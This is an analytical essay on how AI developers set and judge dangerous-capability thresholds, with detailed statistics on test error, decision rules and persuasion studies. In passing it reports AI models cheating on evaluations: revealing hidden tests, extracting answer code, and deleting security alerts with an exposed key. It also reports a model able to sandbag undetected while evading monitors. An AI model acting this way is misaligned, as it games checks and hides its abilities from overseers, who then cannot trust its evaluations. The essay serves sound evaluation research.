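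A simpler method's score can at least provide a lower reference point. In a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell assemble, a freely available protein model scores 0.288, where 1 is a perfect ranking. OpenAI's threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, well above the free model but too low to pass, though it would have passed with a threshold of 0.500.

OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, says they are hard to set, and expects to change them as it learns more. That is reasonable for new tests, as long as the company explains each change.

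### Combining several tests

A developer with several tests needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose there are three tests. Each has a 90% chance of flagging a model that has the dangerous capability and a 20% chance of flagging one that does not, and their errors are independent. The choice of rule then makes a large difference:

| Rule for flagging a model | Chance of flagging a model with the capability | Chance of flagging a model without it |
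|---|---|---|
| It passes all three tests | 73% | 1% |
| It passes at least two | 97% | 10% |
| It passes any one | 99.9% | 49% |

If the developer requires a pass on all three tests, it almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of the dangerous models. If it requires only one pass, it misses almost no dangerous models but flags nearly half of the harmless ones. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If poor prompts hold a model back on one test, they will probably hold it back on the others, so accepting a pass on any one test would catch fewer dangerous models than the table shows.

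Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity only if it passed all three tests. OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each one required the skills to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently. It assigned one test to each skill. If an attack requires all three skills, a model that lacks one should not be able to carry out the whole attack. But because a model has to pass every test, a misleadingly low score on one of them can place a dangerous model below the threshold.

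Passing all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because the tests were easier than real attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because the company could no longer rule out that level of capability.

In biology, OpenAI uses judgment to weigh the test results. Astra reached the threshold on three of the four tests but missed it on ProtocolQA. Under the cybersecurity rule, that one miss would have kept the model below High, but OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Treating the two areas differently is defensible because the four biology tests measure overlapping skills, so a low score on one does not show that the model lacks a skill an attacker needs.

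A developer that relies on judgment can give less weight to a poor test, but it can also decide which tests are poor after seeing the scores. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests Astra passed had become too easy to be informative. A company that wanted a lower rating could have set those two aside, leaving one pass and one fail. OpenAI kept the High rating, but the outcome would be easier to trust if the company had decided in advance how to treat a test it came to doubt.

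### What a full pre-registration would fix

An indicative threshold is only one part of a pre-registration. A developer that fixes the number but leaves the rest open can still change the result in several ways. A full plan would specify:

- The model version. Developers save many copies of a model during training, and some are "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. On the SHP2 test, a helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a test about coronaviruses, the helpful-only version did better. OpenAI reports the higher score on the SHP2 test, which is a sensible rule, but it should choose the rule before it sees either score.
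- Elicitation. The plan would list the prompts, tools, time limits and computing power. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company says that it tests dangerous capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, and tests everyday safety at the lowest setting that users get.
- The tasks. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one cybersecurity test because of technical problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Depending on how it would have done on the other six, its score on the full test could have been anything from 76.5% to 91.5%. The plan would explain how to treat missing tasks.
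- What counts as success. In a simulated attack on a computer network, GPT-5.3-Codex set off security alerts, then found a key that OpenAI had exposed by mistake and used it to delete them. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model failed on later attempts. The system card records a fail. A developer could also argue for a pass, since real networks contain mistakes too.
- The number of runs and the metric. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt. If the metric is the average success rate, it scores 10%. If one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, it has an 81% chance of passing. OpenAI uses the second kind of metric for its simulated networks, and an average over three runs where it wants to measure consistency.
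- The treatment of refusals. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training does not hide a capability, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out instead. That would give about 86% here, since the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60.
- The combination rule. The plan would state how many tests a model has to pass, whether some carry more weight than others, and what would justify discarding one.
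- The decision rule. The plan would state whether the score itself has to pass the threshold or whether the developer will allow for error in the score, and what happens if the result is unclear.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to test a model at its most capable settings, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available software for running it, but does not fix the number of runs, the rule for combining results or the numerical thresholds.

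Even a developer with a plan this detailed might need to depart from it. OpenAI discovered that in one biology test, some early versions of Astra had inferred that each question had exactly one right answer from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". Relying on a broken test just because the plan required it would be foolish. The developer could report and explain the change, as researchers do in clinical trials.

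### What developers publish, and when

None of the three developers appears to publish a full plan of this kind before testing a model. In its framework, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its tests, the results and the reasons for its decision, but the numerical thresholds usually appear in the system card, alongside the results, and some are not given as numbers even there. The GPT-5.3-Codex card states that the model passed all three cybersecurity thresholds but not what they were. The Astra card reports a score of 78% on a test of fixing faulty AI experiments and states only that this was below the threshold.

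Anthropic's system cards have generally given the cut-offs together with the results. Google DeepMind has tended to report whether a model reached an alert threshold, with less detail about the score that counts as reaching it.

OpenAI comes closest to public pre-registration when it reuses a test. It published the 36.4% threshold for TroubleshootingBench in the February card, seven months before Astra's result, so anyone could check that the threshold had not changed. Outsiders can't make the same check for the new Critical tests in biology, because their thresholds appeared in the same card as Astra's scores.

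Industry-wide thresholds, such as the perplexity thresholds OpenAI has proposed, would have to be public before companies tested against them. In its 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI expects that interpreting the shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", so companies would still need to agree in advance on who makes that judgment and how.

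## The GPT-4o persuasion rating of 2024

OpenAI judged how persuasive GPT-4o was by comparing its effect on people's political opinions with that of human writers and speakers. OpenAI ran one study for text and another for voice, and reported both in the system card of 8 August 2024.

### What "medium" meant

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined each level of persuasion by the most persuasive kind of human communication a model could produce at almost no cost. Strong persuasion, such as a campaigner's one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, normally takes people a lot of work.

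Low-quality articles are already common and have little impact, so OpenAI expected a low-level model to make a negligible difference. A model could reach medium by being as persuasive as either typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which could help both campaigners and scammers. It thought a high-level model, which it called a "country-wide change agent", could dramatically affect elections, and a critical-level model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

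OpenAI attached no scores to these definitions. It included a template scorecard with "X%" in place of numbers. The tests in it ranged from charity appeals and phishing emails to talking employees into copying the model's weights. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported only on political persuasion.

### The text study

OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o changed participants' opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and compared them with articles by professional human writers. It made twelve comparisons, probably one for each combination of format (article or chatbot), topic and political group (liberal or conservative). GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the human writers overall, but it exceeded them in three of the twelve comparisons. OpenAI concluded that the persuasion risk from GPT-4o's text had marginally crossed from low into medium.

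It is hard to see how this follows from the definition of medium, which requires a model only to match typical human writing. GPT-4o clearly belonged in medium if it was about as persuasive as the professionals, but it may have belonged in low if it was much less persuasive. "Not more persuasive" is consistent with both. To show that results are comparable, researchers usually decide in advance how large a difference they will ignore, then check that the measured difference is smaller than that, even allowing for error. OpenAI instead reported how often GPT-4o did better, and it did not publish the cut-off it had pre-registered.

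OpenAI also did not explain what it meant by "exceeded". Suppose that GPT-4o was exactly as persuasive as the human writers. If "exceeded" just means that GPT-4o's average effect was higher, each comparison is a coin flip, and the chance of at least three wins in twelve is

1 − (1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 98%,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get no wins, one win and two wins. GPT-4o should have won about six times. The chance of three wins or fewer is only 7%, so the result would be weak evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive than the human writers.

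If "exceeded" means that GPT-4o's lead was statistically significant, with a 5% chance of a false positive in each comparison, the chance of at least three wins is

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ − 66 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 2%.

In that case luck is a poor explanation, and GPT-4o was probably more persuasive than the human writers with some groups on some topics. The template scorecard is slight evidence for this stricter meaning, because OpenAI's example of a medium rating there was articles that changed beliefs "significantly compared to human-generated controls".

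Both calculations treat the twelve comparisons as independent, which they probably weren't. OpenAI may well have compared GPT-4o's article and its chatbot with the same human article, and if that article was weak, both would have looked good. In the extreme case where all four comparisons on a topic succeed or fail together, there are only three independent tests, and the chance of at least three wins is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. So even on the stricter meaning, one badly chosen human article could explain the result.

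### The voice study

OpenAI changed its method for voice, comparing audio clips and conversations by GPT-4o with the same formats by people in a study of more than 3,800 participants. It measured the effect on participants' hypothetical party preferences, then surveyed them again a week later. The participants lived in US states where none of three forecasters expected a close Senate race, presumably so that the study could not influence one. After the second survey, OpenAI played them clips supporting the opposite side to limit any lasting effect.

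OpenAI reported these effects, in percentage points:

| Format and time | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip, immediately | 6.08 | 7.82 | 78% |
| Conversation, immediately | 5.74 | 8.85 | 65% |
| Audio clip, one week later | −0.72 | 1.19 | None |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.82 | 1.78 | 46% |

OpenAI rated the voice low, but the clips may have been a close call too. They would have reached medium if OpenAI had counted 75% of the human effect as comparable, and would have just missed it with a cut-off of 80%.

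The higher rating for text doesn't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech, because the two studies measured different opinions against different baselines. OpenAI compared the text chatbot with an article and the voice chatbot with a live human conversation. People were more persuasive in conversation than in audio clips, so the voice chatbot's effect was 65% of the human conversation's but would have been 73% of the human clip's.

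Little of the effect lasted a week, whether the persuader was GPT-4o or a person. GPT-4o's conversations kept about 14% of their initial effect and human conversations about 20%. The negative figure for GPT-4o's clips is probably noise. OpenAI reported no follow-up for text, so it is unknown whether the effect that led to the medium rating lasted any longer.

### The verdict

The framework had no borderline level, so the scorecard listed the Safety Advisory Group's "borderline medium" rating as "Medium". This did not block release, since OpenAI could release medium-risk models. The company had already released GPT-4o's text output before it published the system card.

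A high rating would have had very different consequences. In one of the beta's two worked examples, a model has just reached high for persuasion. OpenAI would have to withhold the model and protect it from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation operations. The company's leadership would make the final decision, which the board could overrule. GPT-4o was rated one level below high, although OpenAI had not published a score that would indicate a "country-wide change agent".

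### Later ratings and the end of the category

By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had risen to medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI had also changed its tests. In the system card for GPT-4.5, published that February, OpenAI (2025) reported no human participants. It used two games between AI models, with GPT-4o as the victim:

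- In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of another model that has been given $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, more than any other model tested, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research, OpenAI's system for long research tasks, took the largest share of the available money, 21%.
- In MakeMeSay, a model tries to trick another into using a codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time. Deep research succeeded 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o.

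Which model counts as more persuasive therefore depends on the game, and in MakeMePay on whether OpenAI counts payments or dollars.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium both before and after safeguards, and summarised its finding by citing the model's "state-of-the-art performance" on these tests. But beating other models at a game doesn't show that a model matches a typical human writer, and GPT-4o may be easier or harder to fool than a person. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem, writing that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion risk also depends on how people personalise and distribute content, and on how often others see it. The influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence.

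Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given that language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings and other institutes, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give risks lower priority just as their models approached them. A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service. He argued that the risk of persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than the risk of weapons or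 hacking.

The GPT-4o studies support his view that testing is difficult. Bogen also has a point, since OpenAI's models had reached medium and the next level up restricted release. But the difficulty is as much a reason to improve the test as to drop it, and rules on political use only work if OpenAI notices people breaking them.

### How persuasive current models are

Researchers have since run much more informative tests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026, since updated, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The persuading models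 included a version of GPT-4o and newer models from several companies. The researchers prompted the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
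| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. The AI beat the coached debaters even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

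The comparison with random members of the public is close to the beta's standard for medium, which is a conversation with a "typical randomly-assigned individual". The AI models moved opinions by about 12.9 points, nearly three times as much as these people did. That would be more than a marginal crossing under any reasonable definition of "comparable" or "exceeded".

Most of the AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. GPT-4o's result in the voice study might have been weaker partly because a model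 can't fit nearly as many claims into speech as into text, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

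When the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and the political conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from ordinary voters.

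It is unclear whether OpenAI would have rated any of these models high under the beta. A "country-wide change agent" presumably has to reach many people and hold their attention, and experiments with single conversations measure neither ability. A lasting two-point shift in votes could decide a close election, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to decide on a rating before releasing such a model, but the current Preparedness Framework does not require this.

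## How to tell whether a score has crossed a threshold

A test score is an estimate of what a model can do. If OpenAI had repeated its persuasion studies of GPT-4o with new participants, it would have measured somewhat different effects, and a model that completes 60% of a set of tasks today might complete 57% or 63% of them tomorrow. This variation doesn't matter when the score is far from the threshold, but near the threshold the verdict can depend on luck, the developer's margin for error, and how the developer grades the answers.

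### A rule that allows for error

To judge a result, a developer needs the score s, the indicative threshold T and the standard error u. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the score and the result the developer would get from unlimited testing of the same kind. The developer also chooses a multiplier k, which is larger the surer it wants to be. The decision rule is then:

- If s − ku is above T, rule the model in.
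- If s + ku is below T, rule it out.
- Otherwise, the result is undecided.

Suppose the threshold T is 60%, the uncertainty u is 4 points and the multiplier k is 2. A score above 68% counts as crossing the threshold, a score below 52% counts as not crossing it, and any score in between is undecided. These judgments apply to the test score rather than to the capability the test is meant to measure.

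Inspectors face the same problem when they decide whether a shop's scale is accurate enough or a factory's waste water contains too much mercury. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, from OIML, the international body for legally regulated measurements. If an inspector simply compares the measurement with the limit, a result almost exactly on the limit has about a 50% chance of leading to the wrong decision. Moving the cut-off away from the limit makes one kind of mistake less likely but the opposite mistake more likely. The gap between the limit and the new cut-off is called a guard band. With a guard band of 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement, and errors that follow a bell curve, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

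The guard band can go on either side of the limit. An inspector who is mainly worried about letting a bad item through will pass only items that measure well inside the limit, which OIML calls guarded acceptance. Traffic police have the opposite worry. In the guide's example, a radar gun has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of

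100 ÷ (1 − 3.09 × 0.02) ≈ 107 km/h,

where 3.09 is the value of k that gives 99.9% confidence. This is guarded rejection.

Under guarded acceptance, a developer clears a model only when its score is at least ku below T. This is precautionary classification with a numerical margin, because every undecided model gets the stronger safeguards. A developer that adds safeguards only when the score is at least ku above T gives the model the benefit of the doubt, as with the driver at 104 km/h. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule out the capability. That reasoning has the form of guarded acceptance, but OpenAI has not published how unlikely the capability would have to be before it could rule it out.

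Comparing the score directly with T, without a guard band, is reasonable only if the error is known to be small. OIML describes a rule for checking measuring instruments that lets the inspector ignore the error only if 2u is no more than a third of the largest permitted fault. UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, has published guidance called *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), with an appendix on why a direct comparison cannot be a valid decision rule by itself. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card does not explain how OpenAI allowed for error in its cybersecurity scores.

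### How large the error is on a small test

OpenAI published enough about CVE-Bench, one of the cybersecurity tests in that card, for outsiders to estimate the error in its scores. In each challenge, the model must find and exploit a real flaw in a web application without seeing the application's source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, 87%. OpenAI took the difference as a sign of slightly greater consistency and "a potential indicator for Cyber High".

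For a test where each answer is simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), where n is the number of independent questions. If all 34 × 3 = 102 runs were independent, GPT-5.3-Codex's standard error would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 102) ≈ 3.0 points.

By the same formula, GPT-5.2-Codex's standard error would be 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.0² + 3.3²), or about 4.5 points. The 3-point gap is only two-thirds of that, so luck could easily have produced it. If OpenAI ran both models the same number of times, the gap amounts to 92 successful runs against 89. A single challenge that the newer model solved on every attempt and the older one never solved would account for all of it.

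Even this calculation probably understates the error, because the 102 runs are not independent. Three attempts at the same challenge have a lot in common, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were separate questions. The right approach is to average the runs on each challenge, then calculate the standard error from the 34 averages. OpenAI has not published the results for each challenge, but the answer depends on how GPT-5.3-Codex's ten failures were distributed:

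| How the ten failures fall | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| One failure on each of ten challenges | 2.6 |
| Two failures on each of five challenges | 4.1 |
| Three failures on each of three challenges, and one failure on another | 5.0 |

The true figure is probably towards the bottom of the table, since a model tends to find some flaws every time and others never.

More runs would average out the luck within each challenge, but they would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of challenges. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. By his formula, three runs per question instead of one reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by 44%, while an unlimited number of runs would reduce it by only 67%. To reduce the error further, the developer needs more challenges.

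The choice of challenges is a source of error, even though OpenAI ran all 34 of them several times. The High threshold is about attacks on systems in general, and the challenges are a sample of what an attacker might face. This error would not matter if OpenAI only wanted to know how the model does on those 34 web applications. The sample is also not random, because all the challenges involve web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in these less important to an attacker than flaws in operating systems. The formula does not account for this, so the standard error is best treated as a minimum.

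Related questions cause the same problem as repeated runs. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures. For a model that scores near the 36.4% threshold, the standard error is about 3.9 points if the questions are independent, but 6.7 points if the model always gets all three questions about a procedure right or all three wrong. With k = 2, the score needed to rule a model in would be about 44% with the smaller standard error and 50% with the larger. Because OpenAI estimated the threshold from the scores of 12 experts, the developer should widen the margin further.

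Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap between two models four times out of five, with a 5% false-positive rate. This assumes that the developer compares the models question by question, which removes some of the error because both models tend to do badly on the same questions. On the same assumptions, a test with 34 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. CVE-Bench was therefore far too small to show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor.

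Comparing models question by question also doesn't help judge a single model against a fixed threshold. If the 34 challenges happen to be easy, both models' scores will be too high. The gap between them may still be about right, but each score will be too close to the threshold or on the wrong side of it.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High. CVE-Bench was meant to measure that consistency, but it is unclear whether this test decided the ruling. The CVE-Bench threshold is unpublished, but suppose it was 88%. If the scores are compared directly with that threshold, GPT-5.2-Codex fails and GPT-5.3-Codex passes. With k = 2, both results are undecided, even using the smallest standard error in the table.

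### When one mistake is worse than the other

When a result doesn't settle whether the score crossed the threshold, the developer still has to either add the safeguards or leave them out. The better choice depends on how the harm from a missed crossing compares with the harm from a false alarm.

Suppose that missing a crossing is ten times as costly as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Treating the model as over has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), since the developer is wrong only if the model is under. Treating it as under has an expected cost of 10 × p. Adding the safeguards is therefore cheaper when

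10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%.

So the developer should add the safeguards even if it thinks the model is probably under the threshold, unless it is at least 91% sure. With other cost ratios, the cut-off moves:

| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a false alarm | Treat the model as over if the probability exceeds | Lowest score that counts as over |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | T |
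| 3 times | 25% | T − 0.67u |
| 10 times | 9% | T − 1.34u |
| 100 times | 1% | T − 2.33u |

The last column assumes bell-shaped errors and no other information about the model. It lets people choose k by judging how bad each kind of wrong call would be, which seems easier to argue about than a number like 1.34.

With the illustrative CVE-Bench threshold of 88%, a standard error of 5 points and a ratio of ten to one, any model scoring above about 81% would count as having crossed the threshold. Judged by this test alone, GPT-5.2-Codex would also have needed the safeguards.

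With a guard band below the threshold, a larger uncertainty u means that more harmless models get safeguards, so the developer has a reason to write more questions and publish a smaller error. If the developer instead adds safeguards only to models that are clearly over the threshold, it has a reason to keep the test noisy, because noise makes it harder for anyone to show that a model has crossed.

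It is hard to say how many times worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. OIML leaves the choice of limits out of its guide because it treats this as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. It calls the chance of wrongly passing an item the "consumer's risk" and the chance of wrongly failing one the "producer's risk", after the people each mistake usually harms. For AI models, most of the harm from a missed crossing falls on the public, while much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer. A developer that sets the ratio by itself is therefore likely to set it too low. But a very high ratio isn't obviously right, because false alarms also harm other people, such as security staff who lose access to a model that would have helped them find flaws before attackers do.

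The calculation also treats every missed crossing as equally bad. A model barely over the threshold is presumably only slightly more dangerous than one barely under it, so missing it should be less bad than missing a model far over. A fuller calculation would weight each possible level of capability by the harm of missing it, which would generally justify a smaller guard band for a precise test than for an imprecise one that could miss a model far over the threshold.

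What the developer already knew about the model should affect p as well. Suppose that earlier models and the amount of computing power used in training had led OpenAI to expect a CVE-Bench score of about 80%, with a standard error of 4 points, and the measured score is 90% with a standard error of 3. Weighting each figure by one over the square of its error gives a combined estimate of

(80 ÷ 16 + 90 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 16 + 1 ÷ 9) ≈ 86.4%,

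with a standard error of 2.4 points. The probability that the model is over 88% falls from 75% on the test result alone to about 25%. At ten to one the model still counts as over, but at equal costs the verdict flips. This makes prior expectations a convenient place to hide a preference, so the developer should write them down before the test, along with the cost ratio.

The developer can also test the model on extra challenges. This reduces u and may settle whether the score has crossed the threshold, provided that the developer decides beforehand how many to add.

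### Choices that change the score itself

The standard error covers chance variation in the questions and the runs, but not errors that push every run's score in the same direction. OIML assumes that the inspector has corrected for all significant errors of this kind before applying a decision rule. In tests of AI models, these errors can be much larger than the standard error.

One example is METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the number of hours a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

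GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests its answer had to pass, and on another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same test software, and obtained three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

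| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than 20. The confidence interval for the usual method excludes both other estimates because it covers only the uncertainty under that one scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The 270-hour estimate is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks.

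None of the three methods is clearly right, because when a model cheats, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it never could, so 11.3 hours is more like a lower bound. Counting it as success assumes that it always could, which gives an upper bound. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a strong model, so leaving those attempts out makes the interval almost meaningless.

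METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement, and two of them are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which it considers its tasks unreliable. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to handle an unreliable measurement, but an evaluator who relies on the trend is most likely to misjudge a model that really has jumped ahead of it.

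The scoring of cheating had mattered much less a few months earlier, when METR tested the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. Both figures were well inside the confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR's conclusion was the same either way. In that report, METR also considered a model with a horizon of up to about 20 hours not capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk through the two routes it was studying, runaway automation of AI research and models that operate beyond human control. If a developer had set 20 hours as a threshold, which METR did not, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been clearly under it, but the result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on the scoring rule.

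#### Refusals

When a model refuses, the tester also can't tell whether it could have answered. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper bound on the model's score, whereas METR usually counts cheating as failure. OpenAI's convention is safer for a developer that is more worried about missing a crossed threshold than about a false alarm.

Refusals and partial answers can change a score by more than sampling error plausibly could. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, the proportion of questions a model refused or answered only in a safe, partial way was 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model. With 30% of answers missing, the score can change by up to 30 percentage points, whereas the standard error on a 60-question test is at most about 6.5. OpenAI attributed an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score to these refusals,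 but a reader who saw only the raw scores might have thought the model knew less biology than related models.

When the bounds are this far apart, a developer would do better to remove the cause of the gap than to debate how to score the results. For refusals, it can test a version of the model it has not trained to refuse. For cheating, it can close the loopholes in the test or reword the instructions. METR suspects that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

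#### Contaminated, saturated and broken tests

A test is contaminated if the model has seen the answers, in its training data or through web search, which makes its score too high. OpenAI turns off web browsing for ProtocolQA for this reason. Its capture-the-flag test, in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, uses publicly available challenges, so a model may well have read about some solutions. Contamination is hard to detect because a model that has memorised a solution can submit the same answer as one that has worked it out.

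A test is saturated when most models score near the top. It is then of little use for measuring how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI used to report results on high-school and university-level capture-the-flag challenges, but now reports only results on professional ones. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional challenges, which could mean the two models are equally skilled or the test can no longer distinguish them.

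A model's highest possible score may also be well below 100%, because some tasks are impossible. METR reviewed many failed attempts by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Some tasks caused spurious failures because their instructions were ambiguous or they required tools the model did not have. Removing the seven tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR pointed out that this check is biased because it reviewed only failures, so tasks that the model passed for bad reasons would have stayed in.

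Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. Most of the uncertainty in METR's measurements comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models in similar ways. It therefore matters less for following a trend than for judging whether a score has crossed a fixed threshold, which doesn't shift with the scores. Changing the tests can still alter the trend, however. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new test software in January, its estimates changed by different amounts even though the models were the same. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

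#### Weak elicitation

The software that runs a model can have a large effect on its score. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own software, but less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding models. The tasks were not exactly the same, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. METR suspects that Codex suits a different style of work. METR also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Its performance improved only modestly after the first 5 million, which is some evidence that more tokens would not have raised the score much.

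Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, tried to draw out the model's full ability by giving it up to 1,000 turns per challenge, web search and a very high setting for reasoning effort. When the model gave up or asked for a hint, Irregular told it to continue. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of the simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded on all of them. Irregular ran the two models in different software, so it is hard to tell how much of the 14-point difference comes from the models.

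Weak elicitation can make a score too low but not too high, and a symmetric margin of ku doesn't account for this. If a developer knows from experience that outsiders with better tools usually gain 5 points within a few months of release, it should add 5 points to s and still apply the margin for luck when comparing it with T. Models could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

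### A trial with an undecided result

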